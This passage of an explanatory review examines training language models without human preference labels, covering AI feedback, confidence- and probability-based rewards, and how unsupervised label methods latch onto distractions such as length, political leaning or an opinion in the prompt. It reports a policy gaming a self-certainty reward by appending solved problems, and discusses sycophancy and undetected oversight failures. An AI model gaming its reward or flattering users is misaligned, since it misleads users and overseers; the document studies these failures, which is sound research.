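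The judge agreed with each person about as often as the people agreed with each other. But with only 50 comparisons, an agreement rate of 72% has a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 84%. The second AI judge, a newer Qwen model, judged a much larger sample, but two AI judges can agree because they share a bias.

This check covers the judge that scored the finished models, not Qwen-3-32B, which labelled the training data. Nobody checked Qwen's labels against human ones. Its 32 verdicts matched its majority verdict 91.9% of the time on helpfulness and 88.1% on summaries, but a judge can be consistently wrong. Still, the results are unlikely to come from the best-known bias of AI judges, a preference for longer answers, because models trained on synthetic data wrote shorter ones, averaging 82 tokens on helpfulness compared with 288 after training on HelpSteer3.

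A bigger limitation is that the human and synthetic datasets differ in their prompts and answers as well as their labels. The models learned to imitate the preferred answers before any training on preferences, so synthetic data's early lead may come more from the Tülu model's writing than from Qwen's choices. Lee and colleagues' design avoids this problem because the human and AI labels apply to the same answers. Banerjee and colleagues' result can help a developer decide what to buy, but it doesn't show that an AI judge's labels are better than a person's.

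The exact price of a human label matters less, because even at Lee and colleagues' figure of 67 cents each, 10,000 labels would cost $6,700, while synthetic data costing a few hundred dollars did nearly as well or better.

### Absent or inherited?

The main objection to AI feedback, including GPT-4o's labels, is that the judge itself learned from human labels. Sun and colleagues similarly argue that assistants such as Alpaca and Vicuna "indirectly inherit the dependence" on human supervision, because they learned from the outputs of OpenAI's models. Synthetic pairs are cheap partly because someone else has already paid for the human data used to train the models that write and label them.

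How much this matters varies between the studies:

| Study | What supplied the preferences | Human preferences behind the result | Comparison with human-supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | A base model with written principles, for harmlessness only | All helpfulness labels, and the assistant that wrote the first answers | Human raters, but with changed instructions |
| Lee and colleagues | PaLM 2, tuned to follow instructions but not by reinforcement learning | Human labels helped to choose the judge's prompt | Human raters, same pairs of answers |
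| Sun and colleagues | Nothing, as the method uses no preferences | None in training | Only with models from other base models |
| Yang and colleagues | The choice of prompt | None in the preference pairs | None among the main tests |
| Yuan and colleagues | The policy itself, after a human-written start | Depends on the starting data | Only with other companies' models |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Qwen-3-32B, a finished assistant | Any that went into training Qwen and Tülu | An AI judge, different answers |

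The objection applies only partly to Constitutional AI. In the main version, the judge was a base model with a few hand-written examples in its prompt, so its harmlessness labels didn't come from a model trained on human preferences. But the answers it compared came from a policy trained on text that an RLHF assistant had written and revised. Bai and colleagues used an RLHF assistant as the judge only when they wanted the judge to reason in writing before choosing, because it did this better than the base model.

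Bai and colleagues also tested how well base models can judge without that help, using 438 pairs of answers that they had written or ranked for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The larger models judged much better when they reasoned before choosing. The trend suggested that a base model with more than 52 billion parameters could match a reward model trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The Llama base model's 50% on Alpaca seems to conflict with this, possibly because two answers in Alpaca may differ only slightly, whereas each of the 438 pairs had a better answer by design.

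The AI judges in Lee and colleagues' study also depended on human preferences, though this is easier to miss. The judges had not been through reinforcement learning, but the researchers chose each judge's prompt by testing its agreement with 3,000 to 4,000 human preference labels per task. For summaries, the best prompt agreed with people only 1.9 percentage points more often than the simplest one, yet raters preferred the policy trained with the best prompt to the one trained with the simplest 59% of the time. Someone without human labels would have had to guess which prompt to use.

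So a judge can give useful labels without being trained on human preferences. But none of these studies makes a like-for-like comparison with human labels while keeping human preferences out of the rest of the experiment. The experiment with Claude 4 Sonnet comes closest, because a base model labelled the same pairs as people did, although an Anthropic reward model then scored the assistants.

Developers have generally used AI feedback alongside human labels. Sun and colleagues' 2023 overview lists both Claude and GPT-4 as products of RLHF and constitutional methods together. Lambert describes how AI judges, which began by choosing between two answers, have since also been used to evaluate finished models and, more recently, to score answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Rubrics allow reinforcement learning on tasks where no program can check the answer. Human input then goes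 into the criteria instead of labels, as it went into the principles in Constitutional AI.

Whether inherited labels are a problem depends on why a developer wants to avoid human labels. They hardly matter if the aim is to save money, because one set of human labels can train a judge that then labels data for many other models. They matter much more if the developer worries that people approve convincing but wrong answers. A judge trained on such approvals will tend to repeat them, and choosing the judge's prompt for its agreement with human labellers favours the same mistakes. Lee and colleagues warn that training on AI labels could amplify a judge's biases, and they recommend that carefully trained human experts remain the standard in fields such as medicine and law.

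## Can token probabilities serve as the reward?

A language model assigns a probability to each token in an answer it reads. Several methods published in 2025 and 2026 use these probabilities as the reward for reinforcement learning, so they need neither a judge's verdict nor labelled pairs. (ICM also uses token probabilities, but only to choose between the labels True and False.) These methods have improved small models at maths, and one of them has improved base models at answering ordinary requests. In direct comparisons, though, the base models trained this way still lost most of the time to the assistants that their developers had built from the same base models.

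### Rewarding a model's confidence

The simplest reward of this kind is the model's confidence in what it is writing. Prabhudesai and colleagues proposed a method called RENT in 2025, which rewards low entropy, meaning that the model puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced Intuitor, which uses a related measure named self-certainty:

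self-certainty = average over the answer's tokens of KL(uniform distribution, model's prediction of the next token)

A uniform distribution, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, scores 0. With a vocabulary of four tokens, a prediction of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% scores 0.43, and one of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% scores 2.08. The score would be just as high if the 97% were on a wrong token. *No Free Lunch* (2025) groups self-certainty and low entropy with majority voting, which rewards an answer for matching the model's other answers.

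Intuitor trains the policy with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares answers to the same prompt. The policy writes seven solutions to a maths problem, and each gets a score. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score, divides by the standard deviation, and makes the solutions that scored above average more likely. Developers normally give a solution 1 point if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Intuitor uses self-certainty as the score instead, so nobody has to supply the correct answers.

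Zhao and colleagues built the method for mathematics and code because checking answers there normally requires reference solutions or test programs, which take a lot of work to write. Confidence is also a reasonable guide in these fields, since models tend to be less sure about problems they can't solve. After training, correct solutions to the test problems had higher self-certainty than wrong ones. There is less reason to expect this for a request such as "write a poem about my dog", because a good poem can start in many ways and the model may well be most confident in a clichéd opening.

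The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a base model from Alibaba, on 7,500 problems. Its accuracy on a standard maths test rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% for GRPO with correct answers. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, which tests instruction-following, rose from 3.7% to 7.1%. GRPO with correct maths answers reached 6.9%, so the gain didn't depend on rewarding confidence. Practice at responding to chat-style prompts may explain most of it. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B produced repetitive nonsense when given such prompts and scored 0.2% on grade-school maths. With Intuitor it scored 71.1%, and it can hardly have learned that much arithmetic from its own confidence.

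A confidence reward can strengthen a mistake that the model already makes. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Brazil seven times. It answers "Rio de Janeiro" six times, each with a self-certainty of 2.0, and "Brasília" once, with a self-certainty of 1.3. GRPO gives each wrong answer an advantage of about +0.4 and the right one about −2.4, so training makes the model even less likely to say Brasília.

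The policy can also learn to raise its confidence without answering any better. When Zhao and colleagues calculated self-certainty with a frozen copy of the starting model, the policy began, after about 100 updates, to follow its answer with a different problem that it had already solved, which raised its average self-certainty. Its answers became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. Calculating self-certainty with the current policy prevented this in their experiments, but it would not help with the Brazil example, because the policy's certainty about Rio grows during training.

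### Scoring an answer with another model

Matt Gorbett and Hossein Shirazi wanted a reward that didn't come from the policy itself and that would work for requests with no single right answer. In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, published in May 2026, they have a second model read the policy's answer and measure how surprising it finds each token:

CME of a token = −log(probability the scoring model gives that token, given the request and the answer so far)

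The reward is the negative of this number, so the policy gets a higher reward for tokens to which the scoring model assigns a higher probability. For example, a user asks for the French for "good evening", and two answers begin "The French phrase is". If the scoring model gives "bonsoir" an 80% chance of coming next and "bonjour" 5%, the answer with "bonsoir" has a CME of 0.22 and the answer with "bonjour" has a CME of 3.00, so their rewards are −0.22 and −3.00. If the group contained only these two answers, GRPO would convert those rewards to +1 and −1.

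GRPO usually gives a whole answer one score, but here it standardizes the rewards separately at each token position. This can indicate where an answer went wrong. But it also compares the tenth token of one answer with the tenth token of another, even if one ends a sentence there and the other starts a list. The researchers call the per-token version a heuristic because their mathematical argument covers only a single score for the whole answer.

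Different models also split text into tokens differently. If the policy splits "unhappiness" into "un" and "happiness" and the scoring model splits it into "unhappi" and "ness", the method divides the log probability of "unhappi" in proportion to letter count. "Un" gets two sevenths of it, and "happiness" gets the other five sevenths plus all of the log probability of "ness".

Gorbett and Shirazi trained models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on 5,000 requests from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and discarded its preference labels. They call these human labels, but the labels came from AI. Each model wrote eight answers to each request. The scoring model was an instruction-tuned version of Google's Gemma, although the paper gives three different names for it. Two AI judges, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then compared answers to the 805 AlpacaEval prompts, with ties counting as half a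 win.

| Starting model | Trained model's win rate against the starting model | Trained model's win rate against the makers' version | Starting model's win rate against the makers' version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B base | 71.4% | 34.0% | 23.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B base | 55.0% | 6.5% | 7.2% |
| Gemma-3-1B base | 61.2% | 9.2% | 4.0% |
| OLMo-2-1B after supervised fine-tuning | 61.4% | 44.0% | 40.8% |

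The makers' version is the company's own instruction-tuned model in the first three rows and OLMo trained with DPO in the last. (The paper's heading for the last column has the two models the other way round, but its other results for the Qwen and Llama pairs show that these are the starting model's win rates.)

Every model improved on its base model, which is the result the abstract emphasizes. But a base model is easy to beat because it often doesn't answer the request at all, so a model can win 55% or even 71% of comparisons against one and still be a poor assistant. The comparison with the makers' own instruction-tuned versions matters more for judging whether this method can replace ordinary training. On the Bradley-Terry scale, Qwen closed about 45% of the gap to its instruction-tuned version, Gemma closed about 28%, and Llama closed none.

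The paper also claims that the method "matches" DPO on OLMo without using preference labels, but the DPO version won the direct comparison by 56% to 44%. With 805 prompts, the 95% interval for the 44% runs from about 41% to 47%, so chance in the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain the loss. A less direct test, which compared each OLMo model with a small Gemma assistant, gives the claim some support. The DPO version won 37.6% of those comparisons and the label-free version won 36.2%, a difference too small to tell them apart. However, the direct comparison is stronger evidence of which model is better.

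### A reward or a way of copying?

Using an instruction-tuned scoring model brings back the inherited human supervision found in AI feedback. Nobody labels a preference in these runs, but the policy earns rewards for writing what a finished assistant would probably have written. If the reward is the log probability of the whole answer, its average is

−(entropy of the policy) − KL(policy, scoring model)

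The second term is largest when the policy writes exactly like the scoring model, because the KL divergence is then zero. Training a small model to reduce this divergence is a known way to make it copy a larger one. This is called distillation, and Gorbett and Shirazi acknowledge that their method is a form of it. They mention that a KL penalty for drifting from the starting model limits how far the copying can go, but their listed settings give that penalty a weight of zero. The first term rewards the policy for varying its answers less. They saw no collapse into repetitive answers, though they trained for only one pass through the 5,000 requests.

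A probable answer can also be false. In one failure the researchers report, the official instruction-tuned Qwen model was asked for the capital of Australia and correctly answered Canberra. After training with CME, it gave the same answer but falsely added that Canberra is Australia's largest city, lies on the northern coast and has over 3 million people. A reward for expected wording does little to discourage these errors, because they read like sentences from an encyclopaedia.

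Using a base model as its own scoring model tests whether it can improve without copying an assistant. Gorbett and Shirazi did this with Qwen2.5-0.5B. They also tried a scoring model with random weights, which contains no information about language.

| Scoring model | Win rate against the untrained base | Win rate against the instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 50% by definition | 23.0% |
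| Random weights | 55.8% | 22.8% |
| The base model itself | 63.0% | 25.2% |
| Instruction-tuned Gemma | 70.0% | 34.0% |

The base model learned something from its own probabilities, since its 63.0% win rate against the untrained base is well above both 50% and the result with random weights. Against the instruction-tuned version, its win rate rose only 2.2 points to 25%, a gain within the margin of error for samples of this size. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a model that beats the untrained base 63% of the time should beat the instruction-tuned version about 34% of the time. Perhaps the training removed faults, such as rambling, that decide comparisons between two poor answers but rarely those between a poor answer and a good one.

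This is the paper's closest example of a base model training itself to be an assistant, and it covers only one very small model. Larger base models have learned more, so their probabilities might work better as the reward. The results with Gemma as the scoring model don't show whether size helps, because Gemma differed from the Qwen base model in family and instruction tuning as well as size.

The paper also reports that RENT, applied to the same Qwen base model, beat the untrained model in 58.0% of comparisons but beat the instruction-tuned version in only 16.0%, less often than the untrained model did. That would fit the worry about rewarding confidence on open-ended requests. But these figures need confirmation, because the researchers write in the limitations section that they did not run RENT directly, which contradicts their table.

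### Gains from random rewards

The control with random weights matters because some models improve whatever the reward is. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported this effect. According to Gorbett and Shirazi, Qwen2.5-Math models got substantially better at maths when the rewards were random, and even when they favoured wrong answers, but Llama and OLMo models did not. One interpretation is that reinforcement learning can bring out something Qwen models already learned in pre-training, even when the reward contains no information about it.

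Unlike a random reward, a random scoring model gives the same text the same meaningless score every time, so a policy can learn which text it scores highly. Its predictions probably differ very little between answers, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns even tiny differences into full-sized rewards. Qwen scored 55.8% against its untrained version with this scoring model, slightly higher than the 55.0% Llama scored with a real one. Gorbett and Shirazi ran this control only on Qwen, so they can't show how much of the gain on Llama, Gemma or OLMo came from the content of the reward.

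Random rewards don't always help Qwen either. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, they led to a collapse, as did a reward for low entropy. The effect seems to depend on the model and the training settings, so one study's result can't serve as another's control.

### Is there a reward model inside every language model?

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, give a theoretical argument for using token probabilities. Their starting point is inverse reinforcement learning, which watches an expert at work and infers what reward would explain the expert's choices. If the authors of the training text are the experts, then predicting their next token and inferring their reward turn out to be the same problem. The reward for each token is

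α × log(probability of the token) + V(text before the token) − V(text after it)

where V is a value that the model's outputs assign to the text so far, and α is a constant. When the rewards for a whole answer are added up, nearly all the V terms cancel, because the text after one token is the text before the next. That leaves

α × log(probability of the whole answer) + a term that depends only on the prompt

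Comparing two answers to the same prompt therefore means comparing how probable the model finds them.

One consequence is a bias towards short answers, which Askell and colleagues had corrected for. If every token has a probability of 80%, an answer of 10 tokens scores −2.2 and one of 50 tokens scores −11.2 (with α at 1 and the prompt term left out). Another consequence is that the reward depends on who the experts are. For a base model, they are the people who wrote its pre-training text. Answers common in the training data get a higher reward, as Li and colleagues note, so a widespread misconception would score well.

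The paper also proves that reinforcement learning with this reward tightens the limit on how far the policy can fall short of the expert. After training, the limit grows in proportion to the answer's length, rather than with the square of the length as it does for the original model. But these are worst-case limits, so a tighter one doesn't guarantee a better policy. The proof also assumes that training finds the best policy. Repeating the procedure brings no further gain, because a policy that is already optimal for its reward yields the same reward again.

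Li and colleagues tested the reward on RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, where it picked the better answer 70.2% of the time. The best trained reward model they compared it with scored 70.1%. The reward itself used no labels, but the probabilities came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an assistant already trained with human data, and that data influenced every score. The result shows that an assistant's probabilities contain a good deal of information about which answers people prefer. It doesn't show whether a base model's probabilities do too, which is what matters for training without human labels.

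The reward also depended heavily on the instructions. Its accuracy on academic questions was 76.9% with a prompt suited to them, but 32.0% with a prompt about literature and art. So someone still has to choose the words that specify what to reward, as with ICM.

For reinforcement learning, the researchers used a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and raised its average score on five maths tests from 33.0 to 38.8. Shao and colleagues found that this model family could improve with random rewards. The main results include neither a random-reward control nor an assistant trained to answer general requests.

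### POLAR and its human rankings

Another way to save labels is to train a reward model mostly on unlabelled text and add human judgements at the end. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called POLAR. As in an ordinary reward model, the score comes from an output trained to produce it, not from token probabilities. But POLAR reads a reference answer and a candidate answer together, and scores how similar the policies that produced them seem.

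For the unlabelled stage, the researchers took openings of ordinary texts and had language models continue them. One model wrote two continuations, A1 and A2, and a different model wrote a third, B1. Training minimized

−log(logistic(score of A1 with A2 − score of A1 with B1))

so the reward model learned to recognize when two texts came from the same source. The data came from 184 models and training checkpoints and amounted to 3.6 trillion tokens for the larger, 7-billion-parameter version.

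Knowing that two texts have the same author doesn't show which text is better. To teach the reward model this difference, company staff ranked three answers to each of about 150,000 prompts. The best answer became the reference, and the model learned to score the second-best answer as closer to the reference than the worst. Before this stage, the 1.8-billion-parameter version predicted human preferences with 66.3% accuracy, about the same as a simple measure of similarity based on OpenAI's text embeddings (65.5%). Afterwards it reached 74.0%. Dou and colleagues conclude that the human rankings are necessary.

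The unlabelled stage made the rankings more useful. When the researchers trained InternLM3-8B-Instruct using the larger POLAR model as the reward model, its average score on 20 benchmarks rose from 56.5 to 63.2. With a reward model trained on the human rankings without the unlabelled stage, it rose to 60.8. So roughly a third of the improvement came from the unlabelled data.

Human data entered this experiment in two other places. The policies were already instruction-tuned, and the reference answers for reinforcement learning came from GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and two DeepSeek models. The references strongly affect the scores. In one example, the question is how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry", and the reference is a single sentence giving the answer, three. A candidate that reworded this sentence slightly scored −1.3, one that reached the same answer by counting through the letters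 scored −6.5, and a wrong answer scored −9.9. POLAR scored both correct answers above the wrong one here, but it also rewarded the policy for resembling an existing assistant.

The paper presents POLAR's 150,000 labelled examples as far fewer than other reward models need. That is true for one competitor, which learned from 15 million. For another, Skywork, the paper gives 40 million in one table but 80,000 pairs in its description of the same model. The lower figure would be fewer than POLAR used. *GRAM*, another reward model that starts with unlabelled data, also finishes with supervised training on labels.

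## When does training without labels learn the wrong thing?

Methods that avoid human preference labels rely on a model to recognize the quality a developer has in mind. Wen and colleagues built a task on which this was bound to fail. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun", and counted that one as better. But they asked the base model, Llama 3.1 70B, only which poem was better, and ICM did no better than random guessing.

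The researchers conclude that ICM can't bring out a concept unless it is salient to the base model. Salience is how readily a model treats a feature as the difference between the examples it is given. A model probably connects good poems with rhythm or imagery, and has no reason to connect them with the sun.

ICM may have scored 50% because it sorted the poems very consistently by a quality unrelated to the sun, not because its labels were random. If so, its labels would have predicted one another well, and someone who saw only ICM's own score would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

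### Many features pass the same test

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) had already shown in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that this problem is general. They studied CCS, which fits a probe to a model's hidden states and assumes that few features other than truth behave consistently when a statement is negated.

They proved that the CCS formula doesn't single out truth. Questions can be divided into two groups in any way, such as by whether they have an even number of letters. Suppose a probe gives the "Yes" statement a probability of 1 and the "No" statement 0 for the first group, and the reverse for the second. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so both parts of the formula are zero, which is the best possible result. A second proof covers probes that are less than certain. After correcting a small asymmetry in the formula,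 the researchers showed that reversing a probe's answers on any set of questions doesn't change its total penalty.

The proofs show that such probes exist, but training may never find them. For example, a simple probe might be unable to compute the number of letters from a hidden state. The feature a probe learns depends on which features stand out in the hidden states, so the researchers ran experiments to identify them.

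The first experiment used DeepMind's Chinchilla model and prompts about whether film reviews were positive or negative. Each prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%. Two methods simpler than CCS sorted the reviews by the added word. One of them, principal component analysis (PCA), just finds the direction in which the hidden states vary most. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, also sorted the reviews by the added word.

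In a more natural version, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whom everyone copies, and gave a randomly chosen opinion of each review as hers. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. A probe trained on correct labels still did well, so the hidden states contained the right answer. Farquhar and colleagues admit that the unsupervised probes may have detected something simpler than an opinion, such as whether the same word appeared twice.

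That explanation fits another test less well, because the prompt didn't include Alice's view of the final example. It showed her answering questions about the topic of a text. Because she dislikes capitalism, she always answered wrongly when the topic was a company. Almost half of the CCS probes gave her wrong answer for companies while staying accurate on other topics. PCA was mostly accurate on both companies and other topics.

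The researchers expect later methods to have the same weakness even if they use stricter consistency rules. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a language model predict text from the internet, and each of those sets of beliefs can be as consistent as the truth.

Wen and colleagues reply that mutual predictability addresses this problem. It makes the test harder to pass, but labels that follow a salient distraction can also be very easy to predict. Suppose ICM labels ten claims, each shown with an opinion from Alice. The model gives each label a 95% probability if the labels follow Alice's opinions, but only 80% if they follow the truth, because some of the claims are hard to judge. With α at 50, the first set of labels scores −25.6 and the second −111.6. Neither set breaks a consistency rule, so ICM would favor the labels that follow Alice.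 These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate that mutual predictability rewards whichever pattern the model can predict most easily.

### A professor's opinion and a politician's party

In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on more realistic distractions. They gave the base model Llama 3.1 8B two solutions to each GSM8K maths problem, one right and one wrong, and asked which was more correct. Then they added a distracting feature to one randomly chosen solution in each pair.

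In one version, the prompt included the line "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by the answer from one of the solutions. This cut the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. Extra exclamation marks and other unusual punctuation mostly changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and rewriting a solution in the past or future tense mostly changed it by less than 2. The researchers think the professor line had a larger effect because agreement with a character is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense.

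The professor in this dataset was right only half the time, which a model could have learned only from correct labels. Outside the dataset, it would make sense to trust a professor about arithmetic. So although base models seldom drop an answer when a user objects, an opinion in the prompt can still influence the labels they produce.

The researchers did not have to add a distraction to the other two datasets. One, LIAR, consists of political statements labelled separately for accuracy and political leaning. The researchers made sure that the two were unrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched political leaning, as they should. When it asked whether the statement was factually correct, nearly all the methods still sorted the statements more by political leaning than by accuracy. A small model may not know whether many of these statements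 are true, but their wording often reveals their political leaning.

The second dataset contains comments from news sites. When the prompt asked which comments were sexually explicit, most methods' labels matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better. The only exception was bootstrapping, which uses the model's earlier labels as examples for later ones.

These results are a problem for the proposal to replace human labels with written principles. Without labels, developers rely mainly on the wording of the task to tell the model what to look for. In these tests the wording was short and clear, but most methods still followed a more salient feature.

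The study has limits that matter for ICM. It tested prompts and probes but not fine-tuning, and it used bootstrapping instead of ICM because Shrivastava and colleagues had found that bootstrapping was about as accurate and needed much less compute. A full ICM search might do better or worse. The salience tests used only the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and a larger one might represent truth more clearly. But the researchers used correct labels to decide which end of each unsupervised probe meant "true", so the probes could do worse in real use.

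### What this could mean for a helpfulness reward model

Canavan and colleagues mostly studied truth and did not train an assistant, so we can only infer how their results apply to helpfulness. A base model that labels preference pairs could judge responses by their agreement with the user, length or confident tone if one of these is more salient to it than helpfulness.

For example, suppose the base model labels the longer answer in every pair as the more helpful one, and this is correct for 70% of the pairs. The labels never contradict one another, because if A is longer than B, B can't be longer than A. They are also easy to predict from one another. Their 70% accuracy would have looked like a success on Alpaca, where Llama scored 68.0% after training on ICM's labels. The fault might become obvious only in reinforcement learning, when the policy starts writing longer and longer answers.

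The evidence is strongest for agreement, since the professor's opinion harmed results the most in the maths tests, although a professor is not the user. There is less evidence for length. In their blog post about the study, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) name answer length as one of the features behind poor results on another task, telling safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. They didn't test a confident tone.

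Human labellers also slightly prefer responses that agree with the user. A search for labels that all follow one idea could produce labels that always follow such a preference.

Wen and colleagues' results with Claude neither confirm nor rule out this problem, because the reward model that scored their assistants may give higher scores to the same features. A more informative test would compare the length of the two assistants' answers and how often each gives in to a user who is wrong.

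### When one label is rare

Benchmarks often contain equal numbers of True and False examples, but real data may not. For example, if the task is to find answers that break a rule, nearly all the answers may follow it.

This should be a particular problem for CCS, because it subtracts separate averages from the hidden states of the "True" and "False" statements. If every solution in the training data is wrong, all the "True" statements are false and all the "False" statements are true. Subtracting the averages should then remove the difference between truth and falsehood along with the difference between the two words.

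Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct GSM8K solutions in the training data from 0% to 100%. When every solution was correct, CCS and PCA did much worse than with balanced data. When every solution was wrong, they did about as well as with balanced data or better, which surprised the researchers. So unbalanced data doesn't always cause failure, but a developer without labels would not know how unbalanced the data was or in which direction.

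Preference pairs largely avoid this difficulty, because each pair gives one True claim and one False one. The difficulty could return if a model labelled single answers by whether they broke a written principle.

### Confident answers to political questions

Some requests have no correct answer, and labels for them should show uncertainty. To test this, Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to maths problems with political claims that one can't mark as right or wrong, such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental. They used the larger Llama 3.1 70B. A good method would give correct solutions very high scores, wrong ones very low scores and political claims scores in between. They measured this with

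relative confidence = ½ × variance of the maths scores / variance of an equal mixture of maths and political scores

The result is close to 1 if the political scores all lie near the average maths score, and 0.5 if the two kinds of score have the same distribution. Every method that had no correct labels for these data stayed below 0.6. Some of them still scored a correct maths solution above a wrong one more than 80% of the time.

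Some methods failed by mainly separating the maths from the politics. Bootstrapping instead treated political claims like factual ones and marked all the politically liberal answers as correct.

If a base model favours one side in nearly all pairs of political answers, a reward model trained on its labels would score that side's answers much higher, and would probably push an assistant towards that side. If people were equally divided over the same pairs, a reward model trained on their labels would learn to score the answers about the same. Human labels therefore preserve the disagreement, provided the labellers come from both sides.

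### Moral judgements that most people share

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh et al., January 2026) seems more reassuring. ICM did well on everyday moral claims and on most of ETHICS, a benchmark that covers several moral theories. A small Mistral model's accuracy on the commonsense part of ETHICS rose from 67% to 96%, and Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on duty and justice rose from about 58% to 80%.

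However, these benchmarks contain few real disputes. ETHICS includes only scenarios on which most of a group of hired English speakers in the United States, Canada and Britain agreed (four out of five, for example), and it excludes ambiguous ones. One scenario is about feeding a neighbour's dog expired meat. ICM can apparently recover moral judgements that most of these people share, but the benchmark can't show what ICM does when they disagree.

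The team's test on human rights shows another way a model can learn the wrong thing. A claim such as "women have the right to equal pay" can be a moral statement or a description of the law somewhere. An answer of False may be correct as a description, because some governments deny people this right. When the researchers changed "have" to "should have", every model made fewer mistakes, so some of the original mistakes may have come from the wording rather than prejudice. The set also includes claims that should be labelled False, such as that a group is held in slavery, so a model that labelled everything True would not get a perfect score.

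Alizadeh and colleagues also trained two policies to give morally reasonable answers, one with human supervision and one without. For the second, ICM labelled 4,000 of about 199,000 examples, and a first reward model trained on those labels then labelled the rest. The final reward model was between 71.3% and 75.4% accurate, slightly below one trained on human labels. Yet after 10,000 episodes, the policy trained with it won 71.7% of comparisons against the human-supervised policy. The description of the experiment omits the judge's identity, so the policy could have won because its answers were morally better or because the judge liked their style.

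Naming a group removes some of the ambiguity. When Mahbub and colleagues asked for the views of a particular country or party, ICM's labels were about as useful on average as correct ones, but the results varied widely between groups. In the survey of American opinion, ICM's labels helped predict the views of Democrats and Republicans, but not of independents. In the international survey, they greatly improved predictions for Turkey and Jordan, made no significant difference for Russia, and made predictions for Brazil worse. The researchers warn that pre-training text may represent regions with little internet presence poorly. For a country in such a region, a model can produce a coherent set of opinions that most people there don't hold.

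### Partial remedies

One idea is to combine many predictors, hoping that at least some track the truth. Canavan and colleagues built groups of 128 or 256 probes. In one version, each probe votes on the training examples, and the method reverses any probe that disagrees with the group more than half the time. This can cancel random errors, but if most probes follow the same distraction, the group will too.

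Another idea is to add correct labels for easy examples. The researchers used claims that one number is larger than another, which anyone can check. They trained some probes on these claims alone and others on a mixture of the easy labels and the CCS formula. A third method used the easy claims to weight each probe in a group by how often it scored a true claim above a false one. A probe that did this 90% of the time got about 20 times the weight of one that did it 60% of the time.

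The results were mixed:

- Groups of PCA probes were the only methods that avoided sorting the LIAR statements by political leaning, but they made the equivalent mistake on the news comments.
- Probes trained only on easy labels did well at spotting malicious computer commands with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, even though none of their training examples involved commands. With the 8-billion-parameter model they did poorly.
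- Normalizing separate clusters of hidden states, a remedy from earlier work, made little difference when the prompt contained a professor's opinion.

No method did well on every test. Easy labels may have helped less than hoped because they can rule out only distractions that also occur in the easy examples. For example, a probe can't learn whether to trust a professor from a list of claims about numbers, because the list doesn't mention professors. For a helpfulness reward model, the easy examples would need to include pairs in which a short answer is better than a long one, and pairs in which a polite correction is better than agreement. People would have to label these pairs, but the pairs could be simple enough to label reliably.

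Human answers to a few hard questions can also help. When Mahbub and colleagues supplied fixed human answers to the questions on which ICM was least certain, accuracy improved for Britain and Indonesia as well as Nigeria. Four such answers brought accuracy to 76% for Britain and 61% for Indonesia, compared with 61% and 54% when the four questions were chosen at random. In all three countries, ICM's coherence score fell as accuracy rose. This is direct evidence that ICM's search can choose less accurate labels because they score higher on coherence.

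This remedy depends on the model being uncertain about the labels it gets wrong. It would probably not help with a strong distraction such as the professor's opinion, because the model may be most confident about the labels that agree with that opinion.

### Why nobody may notice

An ordinary test set reveals these failures because someone has already established the right answers. Canavan and colleagues warn of silent failures because unsupervised methods are most useful when nobody knows the right answers. They give the example of a method for detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. If it learned to detect something else, the developers might find out only after serious harm.

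Checking a sample of labels by hand can miss the problem even when people know the right answers. With the labels that always favour the longer answer and are right 70% of the time, a careful person who checks 100 pairs will disagree with about 30 labels. That would hardly seem alarming, because OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. To find the fault, the person would have to suspect that length matters, compare the lengths of the answers in the pairs they disagreed with, and see that the shorter answer was better in every one.

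Farquhar and colleagues recommend adding a known distraction to the data and checking whether the labels follow it. This works without trusted labels because the researchers know where they put the distraction. For instance, they could add a user's opinion at random to a set of preference pairs, run ICM and count how often its labels agree with the user. But each check covers only a feature that someone thought to test.

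*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) mathematically defines the problem of training an AI system to report honestly what it believes, including about things people can't observe. It shows that, under some conditions, developers can give the system an incentive to answer honestly by providing correct feedback during training. This result is of limited help because developers may be unable to tell which feedback is correct on the hardest questions.
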